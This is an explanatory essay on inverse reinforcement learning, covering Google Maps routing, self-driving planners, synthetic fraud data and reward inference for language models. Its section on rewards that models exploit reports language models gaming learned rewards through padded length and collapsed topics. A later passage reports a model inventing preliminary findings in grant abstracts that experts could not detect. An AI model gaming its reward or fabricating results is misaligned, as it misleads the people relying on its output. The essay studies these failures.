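Their MDP has 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns between them. They trained on 110 million trips and kept another 10 million for validation, all made by people using the app's navigation. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 stretches of road.

At this size, the road data didn't fit in the processors' fast memory, so the algorithm couldn't start planning or compute even one update. Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, all at the same time. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that each region must be at least as large as a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider every reasonable route between the two ends of a trip.

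The team also compressed the map. Processors work fastest on regular tables, so they stored the network as a table with a row for each stretch of road and a column for each possible turn. If one stretch has five exits, every row needs five columns, and most of them stay empty. The team split stretches with many exits into several with fewer, which made the table slightly longer but much narrower. They also merged stretches that had only one exit with the next one, because the driver has no choice to make there. In the test cities, splitting made training 10% faster, merging made it 2.3 times faster, and the two together made it 2.7 times faster, with almost no change in accuracy.

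A smaller gain came from better starting values. The usual backward pass starts with only the value of the destination, and each sweep carries it one turn further back. Barnes and colleagues start instead with the value of the single best route from each place, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, computes quickly. In the commuter example, the village has a true value of −0.69. The usual method starts it at minus infinity, while the new one starts it at −1, the reward for the high street. The new starting values made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

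### Planning carefully for ten turns

The team's main new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), plans carefully for the next few turns and cheaply after that. It has four steps for each recorded trip:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the value $V_0$ of the best route to the destination from every stretch of road, under the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, RHIP runs the softened backward pass $H$ times, where $s'$ is the stretch that turn $a$ leads to:

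$$V_h(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\{r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s')\}$$

3. Simulated drivers set out from each point on the recorded trip. They choose their first $H$ turns by the softmax, then follow the single best route to the destination.
4. RHIP compares the roads they use with the recorded ones and adjusts the reward.

Three settings of $H$ turn RHIP into older methods. With no limit on $H$, it is the maximum-entropy model. When $H$ is 1, drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it, which is Boltzmann rationality. When $H$ is 0, they always take the best route, as in a 2006 method called maximum margin planning.

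A horizon of 10 turns worked best. With it, the method trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate, although 10 turns is only about a tenth of an average car trip. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest. If so, a change made to save computation also improved the model of how people behave.

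They offer this only as a hypothesis, and another explanation is possible. The maximum-entropy model gives some probability to every route, including those that go round in circles. Suppose every stretch of road has three exits and each turn has a reward of −1. Each extra turn then triples the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.10 and the sum over all routes is infinite. With a reward of −1.2 per turn, the factor is 0.90 and the sum is finite.

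Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, and saw sudden jumps in the training error when rewards approached zero. They controlled the problem by carefully choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules. RHIP avoids this problem because its simulated drivers choose at random only for the first $H$ turns. Some of its small advantage may therefore come from more stable training rather than a better account of how people plan.

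### What made the routes more accurate

Barnes and colleagues compared several methods and several forms of reward in nine cities and regions. The table shows the percentage of car trips in which the driver took exactly the route with the highest inferred reward.

| Form of reward | Maximum margin | Boltzmann | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
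| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| A separate number for every link in the network | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network plus a number for every link | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 42.7%.

A richer reward raised RHIP's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Switching among the three probabilistic methods changed accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on the reward. With the richest reward, RHIP led the next best method by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers (such as mopeds and scooters). Neither lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122), although Barnes and colleagues count both as significant.

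Allowing for some randomness in drivers' choices improved the results a lot, though refining the form of that randomness helped little. Maximum margin planning, which assumes that drivers always take the best route, did about 3 points worse than the weakest probabilistic method in three of the four rows. With a simple weighted sum, it did slightly worse than the hand-tuned penalties.

Most of the gain from richer rewards came from learning separate numbers for each link. This took 360 million parameters worldwide, compared with 144,000 for the neural network. These numbers often corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a gated road as private, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, because the gate is almost never closed, and the algorithm learned to raise that road's reward by a large amount. In Spokane, it learned to avoid a stretch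 that the map wrongly showed as drivable.

Missing or wrong information about the roads was therefore the main limit on accuracy in these cities, much like the missing blood pressure readings in the hospital records. Fixing it took enough computing power to train millions of parameters and data from enough trips to estimate them, but no new theory about what behaviour reveals. However, a parameter fitted to one road link can't help with a road that hasn't been built yet.

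The table shows how well the inferred reward predicts routes that weren't used in training, so it can't show whether that reward is the true one. A score of 100% also isn't realistic, because drivers making the same trip choose different routes. If 60 commuters in 100 take the motorway, 30 the high street and 10 the back lane, a single suggestion can match at most 60 of them. Some drivers were presumably following the app's earlier suggestions, and if so, the recordings partly reflect Google's old routes rather than the drivers' own preferences.

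Another test shows why fit is hard to interpret. Barnes and colleagues trained a reward in each of five cities and tested it in the other four. The largest drop in accuracy, 9.1%, came from using Barcelona's reward in Syracuse. They attribute such drops to local preferences, but accuracy would also drop if the reward had picked up a peculiarity of Barcelona's road network that drivers there don't care about.

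### What did it cost?

The final worldwide training run took 1.4 GPU-years on V100 graphics processors:

$$1.4 \times 365 \times 24 = 12{,}264 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $37,000, and each extra dollar per hour would add about $12,000. This excludes the earlier experiments and the salaries for what Barnes describes as a multi-year collaboration.

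A large company could have managed the final bill even without the faster algorithms. Map compression made training 2.7 times faster, and RHIP was 1.7 times as fast as the maximum-entropy method on a compressed map. If these gains multiply, they made training about 4.5 times faster, and it would have taken roughly 55,000 GPU-hours without them. Dividing the map made the project possible, because the pieces fitted into memory and many processors could work on them at once. This took specialists years of engineering, which a small organisation might find harder to afford than the processors.

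Computing cost still limited what the team could try. They chose most settings using the nine test areas because worldwide training took too much computing to repeat, and they tried only two horizons, 10 and 100, at full scale. Some of their attempts at faster algorithms also failed. Solving the forward pass directly saved time only on networks of up to about 10,000 road segments.

Worldwide, the share of car trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%, measured only in the test areas because worldwide data weren't available. Barnes reports that the model also improved routes in live experiments with users, but gives no figures.

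Barnes and colleagues identify the quality of the demonstrations as the limit. They removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, but still expect the algorithm to have learned some rewards that don't reflect what users want. If many people make the same mistake, this is a form of misspecification, and more trips of the same kind won't fix it.

### Why routing suits IRL

Route finding avoids most of the theoretical problems that IRL has elsewhere. The road map supplies the dynamics, and each turn leads to one known place. A standard algorithm quickly finds the best route for any reward. The aim is to match the routes people take, so the reward only has to rank routes correctly.

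One reward also has to work for every destination. The shaping ambiguity is harmless here, even though changing the destination changes the MDP, which usually raises concerns about transfer. For any given start and destination, shaping adds the same total to every route, so the best route stays the same.

This makes the reward more useful than a policy, which would need a separate set of choices for each of 200 million possible destinations. With a reward, Google can calculate and store one number for each link in advance, then run a fast route search whenever somebody asks for directions. Barnes says this greatly reduces the cost and delay of answering each request.

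Barnes and colleagues suggest learning preferences for individual travellers next, a task for which methods that share components among many agents might save computation.

### Cars and trucks on public roads

Driving a vehicle is harder than choosing its route. Driving requires many decisions a second, other drivers react to the vehicle, and a bad decision can kill someone.

*DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023) presented the first published planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL, which Motional, a self-driving car company, tested on the roads of Las Vegas. The planner generates a set of possible trajectories, scores them with a model trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving, and follows the highest-scoring one. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so this is the maximum-entropy model applied to a short list. Training needs no inner loop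 because the softmax only has to sum over the trajectories on the list. Barnes and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, but rejected it because the route people took was often missing from the list.

DriveIRL had the same problem. Its list of trajectories was much the same in every situation. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these trajectories were usually unsuitable, and sometimes all of them were. The safety driver had to take over several times.

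TreeIRL, Motional's later planner, generates a better list of candidate trajectories by using tree search, which simulates many sequences of speeding up and slowing down over the next eight seconds and concentrates on the promising ones. A hand-written reward guides the search by penalising collisions, sudden changes in acceleration and departures from the speed limit. The planner then passes up to 100 trajectories to the inferred reward, a scoring model trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving. The inferred reward therefore only chooses the most human-like trajectory from a list that already favours safety and progress.

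Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL in more than 7,000 simulated scenarios and on more than 500 miles of road. They found that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared. The tests covered only the car's speed within its lane, not lane changes.

The paper names delay as the main challenge for tree search, because the car needs a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. Planning took 912 milliseconds on a single processor thread when a neural network guided every part of the search, and 10 milliseconds when a simple car-following rule replaced the network. This is a computing limit, but it would apply equally to a planner with no inferred reward. Performance also stopped improving after about 400 rounds of search, so using a faster processor to run more rounds would not have helped much.

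The training data was also a limitation because it included reactions to events that drivers couldn't predict. For example, a driver waiting at a red light can't know when it will turn green, but the recording shows them moving off when it does. A model trained to match the whole recording is penalised for failing to predict when the light will change. Tomov and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to the first moments of each recording.

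Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, appears to have taken IRL further into commercial use. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a system that proposes actions and ranks them by a reward learned from expert drivers. It uses the maximum-entropy model, which Bagnell helped develop in the Pittsburgh taxi study. Aurora launched driverless commercial trucking in 2025 and had passed 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

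It isn't clear how much Aurora's driverless trucks rely on IRL. Bagnell wrote before the trucks entered service, in a post promoting the company's approach. Another Aurora post, *AI transparency the why and how*, lists maximum-entropy IRL among a group of methods that the company had used on the road for years, but it is also the company's account of its own product.

Bagnell says learning from demonstrations falls short in situations that expert drivers have rarely met, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. There may be no recordings to learn from, and any that exist may show the driver making a mistake. More computing power wouldn't supply the missing recordings. Aurora adds fixed rules for these cases, such as never leaving the roadway. It also has people label simulated situations, partly by saying which of two choices is better. Bagnell calls it "slow, expensive, and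 error-prone" to learn what engineers can simply design in.

### Learning from fraudsters

Ant International, a payments company, wanted more examples of fraud for training its fraud detectors. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) used known fraudsters as the experts. They inferred a reward from the fraudsters' payments, then used it to train a policy that produces artificial sequences of fraudulent payments.

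Each action is a complete payment, with a card, a device, an amount, a waiting time and other details. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which depend on what happened to the previous payment. For example, one feature records whether somebody switched to a new card but kept the same device after a rejected payment. The artificial examples raised the main detector's overall ranking score (AUC) by 0.39 points when the reward included these combined features, and lowered it by 0.26 points when it didn't.

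He and colleagues identify two difficulties in building the system:

- **Too many possible payments.** There are far too many combinations of card, device, amount and timing to consider them all. At each step, the policy chooses from 64 candidates. The algorithm adapts 48 of them from changes that real fraudsters made in similar situations, and puts together the other 16 more freely.
- **Unknown responses.** The effect of an artificial payment depends on things the company can't fully observe, such as the balance of the account. He and colleagues therefore simulate the response with a model based on the company's own risk system.

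More computing power would allow a longer list of candidates, though a higher share of free combinations didn't consistently help in the tests. The extra computing power wouldn't reveal the account balances. If the simulated responses are wrong, the policy will learn to react to a payment system that differs from the real one.

The company has deployed the method and tested it for 30 days on part of its payment traffic. It added the artificial examples to the training data of two working detectors. The share of all fraud caught in the 2% of payments that each detector ranked as riskiest rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. Together they caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses.

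In an earlier comparison on recorded data, a much simpler technique gave about two thirds of the gain from IRL. The artificial examples made with IRL raised the share of fraud caught by the company's main detector by 1.62 points, while repeating real examples of fraud raised it by 1.09 points. Examples from behavioural cloning, which copied the fraudsters' choices without inferring a reward, lowered it by 0.36 points.

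Adding the method's artificial examples made the same type of detector less accurate on a public dataset, which contained only 109 fraud sequences long enough to learn from and didn't record whether payments had succeeded. He and colleagues suggest that the shortage of long payment histories may be part of the reason.

Like route finding, this use doesn't require the true reward. An artificial payment is useful if it helps the detector, regardless of the fraudster's actual motives. Analysts also use the reward to find patterns worth investigating, which they can check directly. In one case, the reward led them to someone who tried several cards at one amount, then several more at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of the fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of the legitimate ones, so the pattern is useful evidence even if a different reward would explain the behaviour equally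 well.

The study of serialised fiction used its reward to predict how readers would respond to a change, so it relied on a stronger interpretation of that reward.

### Teams that wrote the reward by hand

Working systems are a biased sample because their builders chose problems where they could tolerate the gaps in theory. This helps explain why those builders report engineering problems and poor data more often than ambiguous rewards. Teams that wanted human-like behaviour but decided against IRL provide some of the missing evidence.

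Researchers at Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley chose to combine imitation with a simple hand-written reward for driving (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *Imitation Is Not Enough*). Two of them, Justin Fu and Sergey Levine, had earlier helped to create adversarial IRL, so they were very familiar with the alternative of learning a reward from demonstrations.

Their reward covers only safety. It penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Writing $R$ for this reward and $\lambda$ for the weight on imitation, they train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

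$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \beta^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,E_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the expert's actions. Imitation teaches the car to drive naturally in ordinary traffic, where recordings are plentiful, while the safety reward becomes the main guide in rare and dangerous situations.

Lu and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to write a reward for good driving in general. Imitation lets them avoid writing the hard parts, such as when to pull out or how sharply to brake. A collision penalty is easy to write but hard to learn from experts, who rarely collide with anything. Lu and colleagues do not mention the computing cost of IRL as a reason for their choice.

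They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, but tested the policies only in simulation. The table shows results after training on the most difficult 10% of recordings. A failure means the car collided or left the road, and progress is the distance it covered along the route relative to the distance the expert covered. The adversarial method is related to GAIL.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of situations | Failures, all situations | Progress, all situations |
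|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation in the hardest situations, but across all situations it failed slightly more often and made less progress. Using only the safety reward gave the worst results overall, with swerving and abrupt acceleration, so a few hand-written penalties can't replace what the car learns from people.

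Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator, in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined method, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car after the car had deviated from the recording. Lu and colleagues also had to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, so someone still has to decide how much safety is worth compared with natural driving, a trade-off that IRL is supposed to infer.

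Robotics researchers have made a similar choice for a different reason. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, argue that IRL often needs features chosen in advance, strong modelling assumptions or many demonstrations. They wanted a robot arm to learn from just five demonstrations. In their method, a language model writes the reward as a short program that measures progress towards the goal, and an optimiser adjusts the program's numbers to fit the demonstrations. They tested it in simulation and in a laboratory, where the arm inserted pegs, opened boxes and unscrewed light bulbs. The same reward worked without retraining when they changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle.

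Their method avoids the ambiguity of inferred rewards by relying less on the demonstrations. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The learned program only adds extra rewards for progress, in a way that doesn't change which policy is best. Demonstrations can't reveal the true value of these extra rewards, but here a wrong value can only slow down learning. However, the method requires somebody who can tell the robot whether it has succeeded, which is much harder when the task is tidying a kitchen than when it is simply putting a peg in a hole.

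## Does reward inference for language models meet the same barriers?

Companies train chatbots on rewards inferred from people's judgements of their answers. If this counts as IRL, IRL is more widely used than it seems. Language models also avoid two difficulties that slow IRL elsewhere, because the dynamics are known exactly and the largest developers can afford a lot of computation.

### Text generation as an MDP

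A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the end of the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The model is the policy, since it gives every possible next token a probability. Only the reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for how good an answer is.

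Text generation avoids some of the ambiguity described earlier because its dynamics are known. Adding a token always has the same effect, whereas a road can close. Shaping also does little harm if no more reward can be earned once the text ends. It then adds the same amount to every complete response to a prompt, as it does for routes between two places, so the ranking of those responses stays the same. But it prevents comparisons between responses to different prompts.

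The MDP is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. As in the tree example, the paths never rejoin, so a backward pass saves no work. Developers instead sample some responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers the reward from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

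$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1) + \exp r(x,y_2)}$$

This is the softmax again, with two options and $\sigma = 1$. Developers then usually freeze the reward and train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as IRL. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the two related but distinct, because IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour instead of paired preferences. RLHF does share the central feature of IRL, since it infers a reward from human behaviour through an assumed behavioural model, although the behaviour is judging instead of acting.

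This difference matters a lot for computing cost. Fitting the reward to comparisons requires only scoring the two responses in each pair, so there is no inner loop. Reinforcement learning happens once, afterwards. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show why demonstrations are harder to use. Given a reward $r$ and an original model $\pi_0$, the best policy under the penalty is

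$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\{r(x,y)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y'\mid x)\,\exp\{r(x,y')/\sigma\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the strength of the penalty. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible response. It is the partition function, and fitting $r$ to demonstrations requires estimating its effect by sampling from a policy trained on the current reward. The inner loop is back. In a comparison, both responses share the same denominator, so it cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses this cancellation to train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward at all.

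Sun and van der Schaar name missing reward signals as the first main challenge in extending reinforcement learning to more language tasks, and computation as the second. They say the "prohibitively high cost" of computation holds back open-source work in particular. They also announce an infrastructure for reward model research, intended to let researchers without GPUs test their ideas. This would make it cheaper to study reward inference, but training a large model with the inferred rewards would cost as much as before.

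### Rewards from demonstrations

Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each token of an expert's response. This is behavioural cloning applied to text. Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations takes more computation, so it is only worth doing if it improves on SFT.

Wulfmeier and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They rewrote IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly, as SFT plus a term that ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows. This version needs no samples from the model. On the largest model, each update took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT. Sampling new text would have added 1,823 milliseconds. The method slightly improved accuracy on mathematics and summarisation,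 and produced more varied text.

They also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked quality, using a version that did sample from the model. The rank correlation between reward and the standard quality score reached 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. They suggest that the correlation was lowest for mathematics because the quality score there depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every token.

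*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting and under standard assumptions, SFT is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method, so a reward for every token can be computed from a fine-tuned model. This fits the earlier finding that the logarithm of a policy is always one of the rewards that explain it. If the reward can take any form, inferring it adds nothing to copying the demonstrations. Any advantage over SFT has to come from restricting the reward or from training the model on its own attempts.

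In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a reward that depends on only eight numbers per response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to distinguish expert responses from the model's own by these numbers, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations. Excluding ties, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's 79.0% of the time after SFT, 72.1% after PARED alone, and 85.8% after SFT followed by PARED. The demonstrations therefore held some information that the model had not learned from SFT.

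The gain was less convincing on a second model. PARED raised its win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no inference from demonstrations, raised it to 75.9%. Both the "experts" and the judge were language models.

### Rewards for reasoning

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which requires a program that can check them. Three groups have tried to replace the checker with a reward inferred from expert solutions.

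Cai and colleagues use one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and then answers. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either labels one as the expert's or labels the pair a tie. Training rewards the critic for labeling correctly and the policy for producing answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial IRL to score the reasoning itself. Its classifier learns from expert reasoning, corrupted copies of it, and the language model's own attempts.

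*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the model it trains. The judge sees only final answers, and the entire reward is its estimate of the probability that each answer came from the reference set.

The table shows accuracy on new problems. The results for Fanconi and colleagues are from the best of three versions of the reward, and those for Bou and colleagues are from the version with the most accurate judge they list.

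| Task | Study | SFT | Inferred reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 with four numbers | Cai and colleagues | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, largest model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Fanconi and colleagues | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Mixed hard questions, Llama3.1-8B | Fanconi and colleagues | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
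| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Reaching a target number in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Working out a molecule's formula | Bou and colleagues | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

Inferred rewards usually beat SFT, and in the most recent study they matched or beat the checker. But some of the gaps between inferred rewards and SFT are misleading. Bou and colleagues' reference answers contained no working, so SFT taught the model to state a seven- or eight-digit product immediately, which it almost never got right. Much of the improvement on multiplication must come from letting the model reason before it answers. SFT was clearly better on the molecule task, where reasoning seems to matter less.

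Fanconi and colleagues gave SFT the experts' full reasoning, which makes their comparison fairer. Their method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, while a checker beat their method in all nine. However, their classifier treats the model's own attempt as good if its final answer matches the expert's. On a question with one right answer, this rule works almost like a checker. Removing the rule in a test on a smaller model cut accuracy from 56% to 31%.

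These methods take much more hardware than SFT. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned every model on eight H100 processors but used 32 to train the largest with their own method. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase, because training with a checker also took 32. Learning the critic made each step 15% slower on the number puzzle and 32% slower on mathematics, and the method also needed more steps. Bou and colleagues also had to train longer than with a checker, and they call the size of the judge a practical bottleneck.

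### Rewards that models learn to exploit

An inferred reward is accurate only for responses like those used to fit it. Training then pushes the model towards the responses that score highest, including those whose scores are too high.

Wiliński and colleagues could see this happening because their reward was simple. The classifier's weights showed that it gave credit for length. When they froze the reward and trained on it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the experts' own. The win rate was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% for SFT alone. Refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate reported above. Leaving length out of the reward worked almost as well, even with the reward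 frozen (83.7%), but this fix required knowing that length was the problem.

A more capable judge can fail in the same way. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge. They told the judge that real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one each time it scored the model's work. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they used their own judge and kept retraining it on the model's output, the abstracts remained varied and nearly all were biomedical.

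Retraining also causes problems. Cai and colleagues found that the policy returned to old tricks once the critic no longer detected them, so they had to keep every past answer and retrain the critic on a sample of these. Fanconi and colleagues sometimes saw the learned reward rise while accuracy didn't, most often when they scored every token. In the worst case, accuracy on school mathematics was 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for SFT.

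More computation helps here because it allows retraining and larger judges. But a reward that keeps changing is less useful as an account of what the experts wanted. Cai and colleagues say their critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that nobody has yet extracted a stable set of criteria from it. As the model's responses become more like the experts', the classifier also has fewer differences to detect, as in GAIL. Retraining therefore improves the policy but does not necessarily produce a reward that anyone could freeze and use elsewhere.

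### Raters who err and raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters choose the better response more often the better it is. Sun and van der Schaar say that researchers traditionally adopted it on heuristic grounds. They also note that others have since proposed alternatives, including one based on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people judge gains and losses. They report that a plain classifier, trained to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, can do better when the judgements are noisy.

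Noise in raters' comparisons is the easier problem, because it averages out as more comparisons are collected. But if raters consistently favour confident answers, the fitted reward will be higher for those answers. This bias is another case of misspecification, and more comparisons won't remove it.

Some qualities are also hard for raters to see. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write grant proposal abstracts from the title alone. People who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD compared each one with a real abstract and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The model had no research results to draw on, yet its later abstracts cited preliminary findings. A reward for resembling real proposals gives credit for such findings whether or not they are real. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge,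 which would require different data.

Disagreement among the people comparing answers causes a separate difficulty. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour a short answer over a long one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer an advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. It gives the same value whether everyone slightly prefers short answers or 60% of people always want short ones and 40% always want long ones. In the second case, a chatbot trained on this reward will give 40% of its users answers they don't want. No amount of computation can separate the two cases if the data don't record who made each choice.

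Sun and van der Schaar describe several responses to this. Some researchers infer a separate reward for each user. Others split the reward into components, one that follows the majority and others that capture the remaining variation in preferences. Wiliński and colleagues fitted one reward for adults and one for children, then trained a single model on both. It beat the original model 80.1% of the time for adults and 91.5% for children. But the team knew which audience each demonstration was for, and language models had written all the demonstrations.

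Knowing everyone's reward function perfectly would still not determine how to combine those functions when one answer has to serve everybody. One method that Sun and van der Schaar cite trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. A developer might instead maximise the average. Comparisons between responses can't show which approach is right, because the choice is about fairness.

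### Is this a fair test of the computing view?

Bou and colleagues came close to running the test proposed earlier, in which only the computation increases. They varied the size of the judge and kept the model it trained fixed. On the coding task, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to 71.8% accuracy and one with 32 billion led to 87.8%, slightly above the checker's 85.8%. Accuracy showed no sign of leveling off below what the true reward could achieve. For tasks like this, computation looks like the main barrier.

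But besides having more computing power, a larger judge has learned more arithmetic and chemistry from its earlier training. This knowledge comes from outside the demonstrations, as a normalisation does. The references were also correct answers to questions that a program could check. Experts who made consistent mistakes or wanted different things would have been a harder test, and the theory predicts trouble in those cases.

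These experiments also used modest amounts of compute. Fanconi and colleagues used four A100 processors, and Cai and colleagues used models with no more than 7 billion parameters. Some of the remaining failures might disappear at the scale leading developers work at. The dynamics are fully known only while the model is writing. Once it holds a conversation or operates software, the next state depends on what the user or the software does.

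Language is therefore a favourable test for the view that computing cost is the main barrier. It removes unknown dynamics and most of the difficulty of transfer, so success here is weak evidence about patients or household finances, where both problems remain. Failures are more informative because they occur despite these easier conditions. Larger judge models and constant retraining have reduced exploitation, and the computing they require keeps getting cheaper. But they have not helped separate a rater's mistakes from the rater's values, or one group's preferences from another's, when both explanations fit the same comparisons.

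## Which research addresses computation, which addresses theory, and do they help each other?

Research on IRL is hard to separate into work on computing and work on theory, because progress on one problem can make the other easier or harder. The table groups the main lines of research by the problem they address.

| Line of research | Barrier it addresses | What success would change |
|---|---|---|
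| Faster algorithms that find one reward | Computation | Smaller teams could work on larger problems, but the reward would be as ambiguous as before |
| A theory of when reward learning works | Theory | Researchers would know which inferred rewards to trust, and when to stop using IRL |
| Estimating every reward that fits | Theory | Users would get a limit on how badly a decision could turn out |
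| Scalable Bayesian IRL | Computation | Users could see how uncertain a reward is, even on large problems |
| Active IRL | Theory, and the shortage of demonstrations | A laboratory could find a reward that transfers with fewer demonstrations |
| Better models of how people choose and judge | Theory | Fewer human mistakes would end up in the reward |
| Comparisons, instructions and corrections | Theory | People could supply information that demonstrations lack |

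### Knowing when to trust a reward

Joar Skalse, who proved the misspecification theorems with Alessandro Abate, wants to build a general theory of reward learning, the family of methods that includes IRL and RLHF. When Skalse and colleagues introduced the STARC distances, they wrote that the field's theoretical foundations "are not yet well-developed". His agenda asks five main questions:

1. How should people express goals to a machine? A reward function is the usual choice, but it can't express some instructions, such as "press this button a finite number of times".
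2. How close does an inferred reward have to be to the true one, and how should researchers measure the distance?
3. Which learning methods get that close, and how much data do they need?
4. How much harm does an error in the behavioural model do?
5. How should a machine act on a reward that is probably a little wrong?

Skalse has partial answers to several of these questions. The STARC distances address the second, and the misspecification theorems address the fourth. On the fifth, he and his co-authors worked out how far one can train a policy on an imperfect reward without making it worse as measured by the true reward. Their result requires a known upper limit on the STARC distance between the two rewards. His publications also include a 2025 paper on why a learned reward with low training error can still lead to high regret.

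He concentrates on IRL partly because it learns from ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than the comparisons RLHF needs. He thinks IRL will probably work if a roughly accurate model of people produces a roughly accurate reward, but that researchers should probably give up on it if small errors in the model can ruin the reward. His worst-case theorems support the pessimistic view, but they don't show how often the worst cases occur, and he says he has done no experimental work on IRL.

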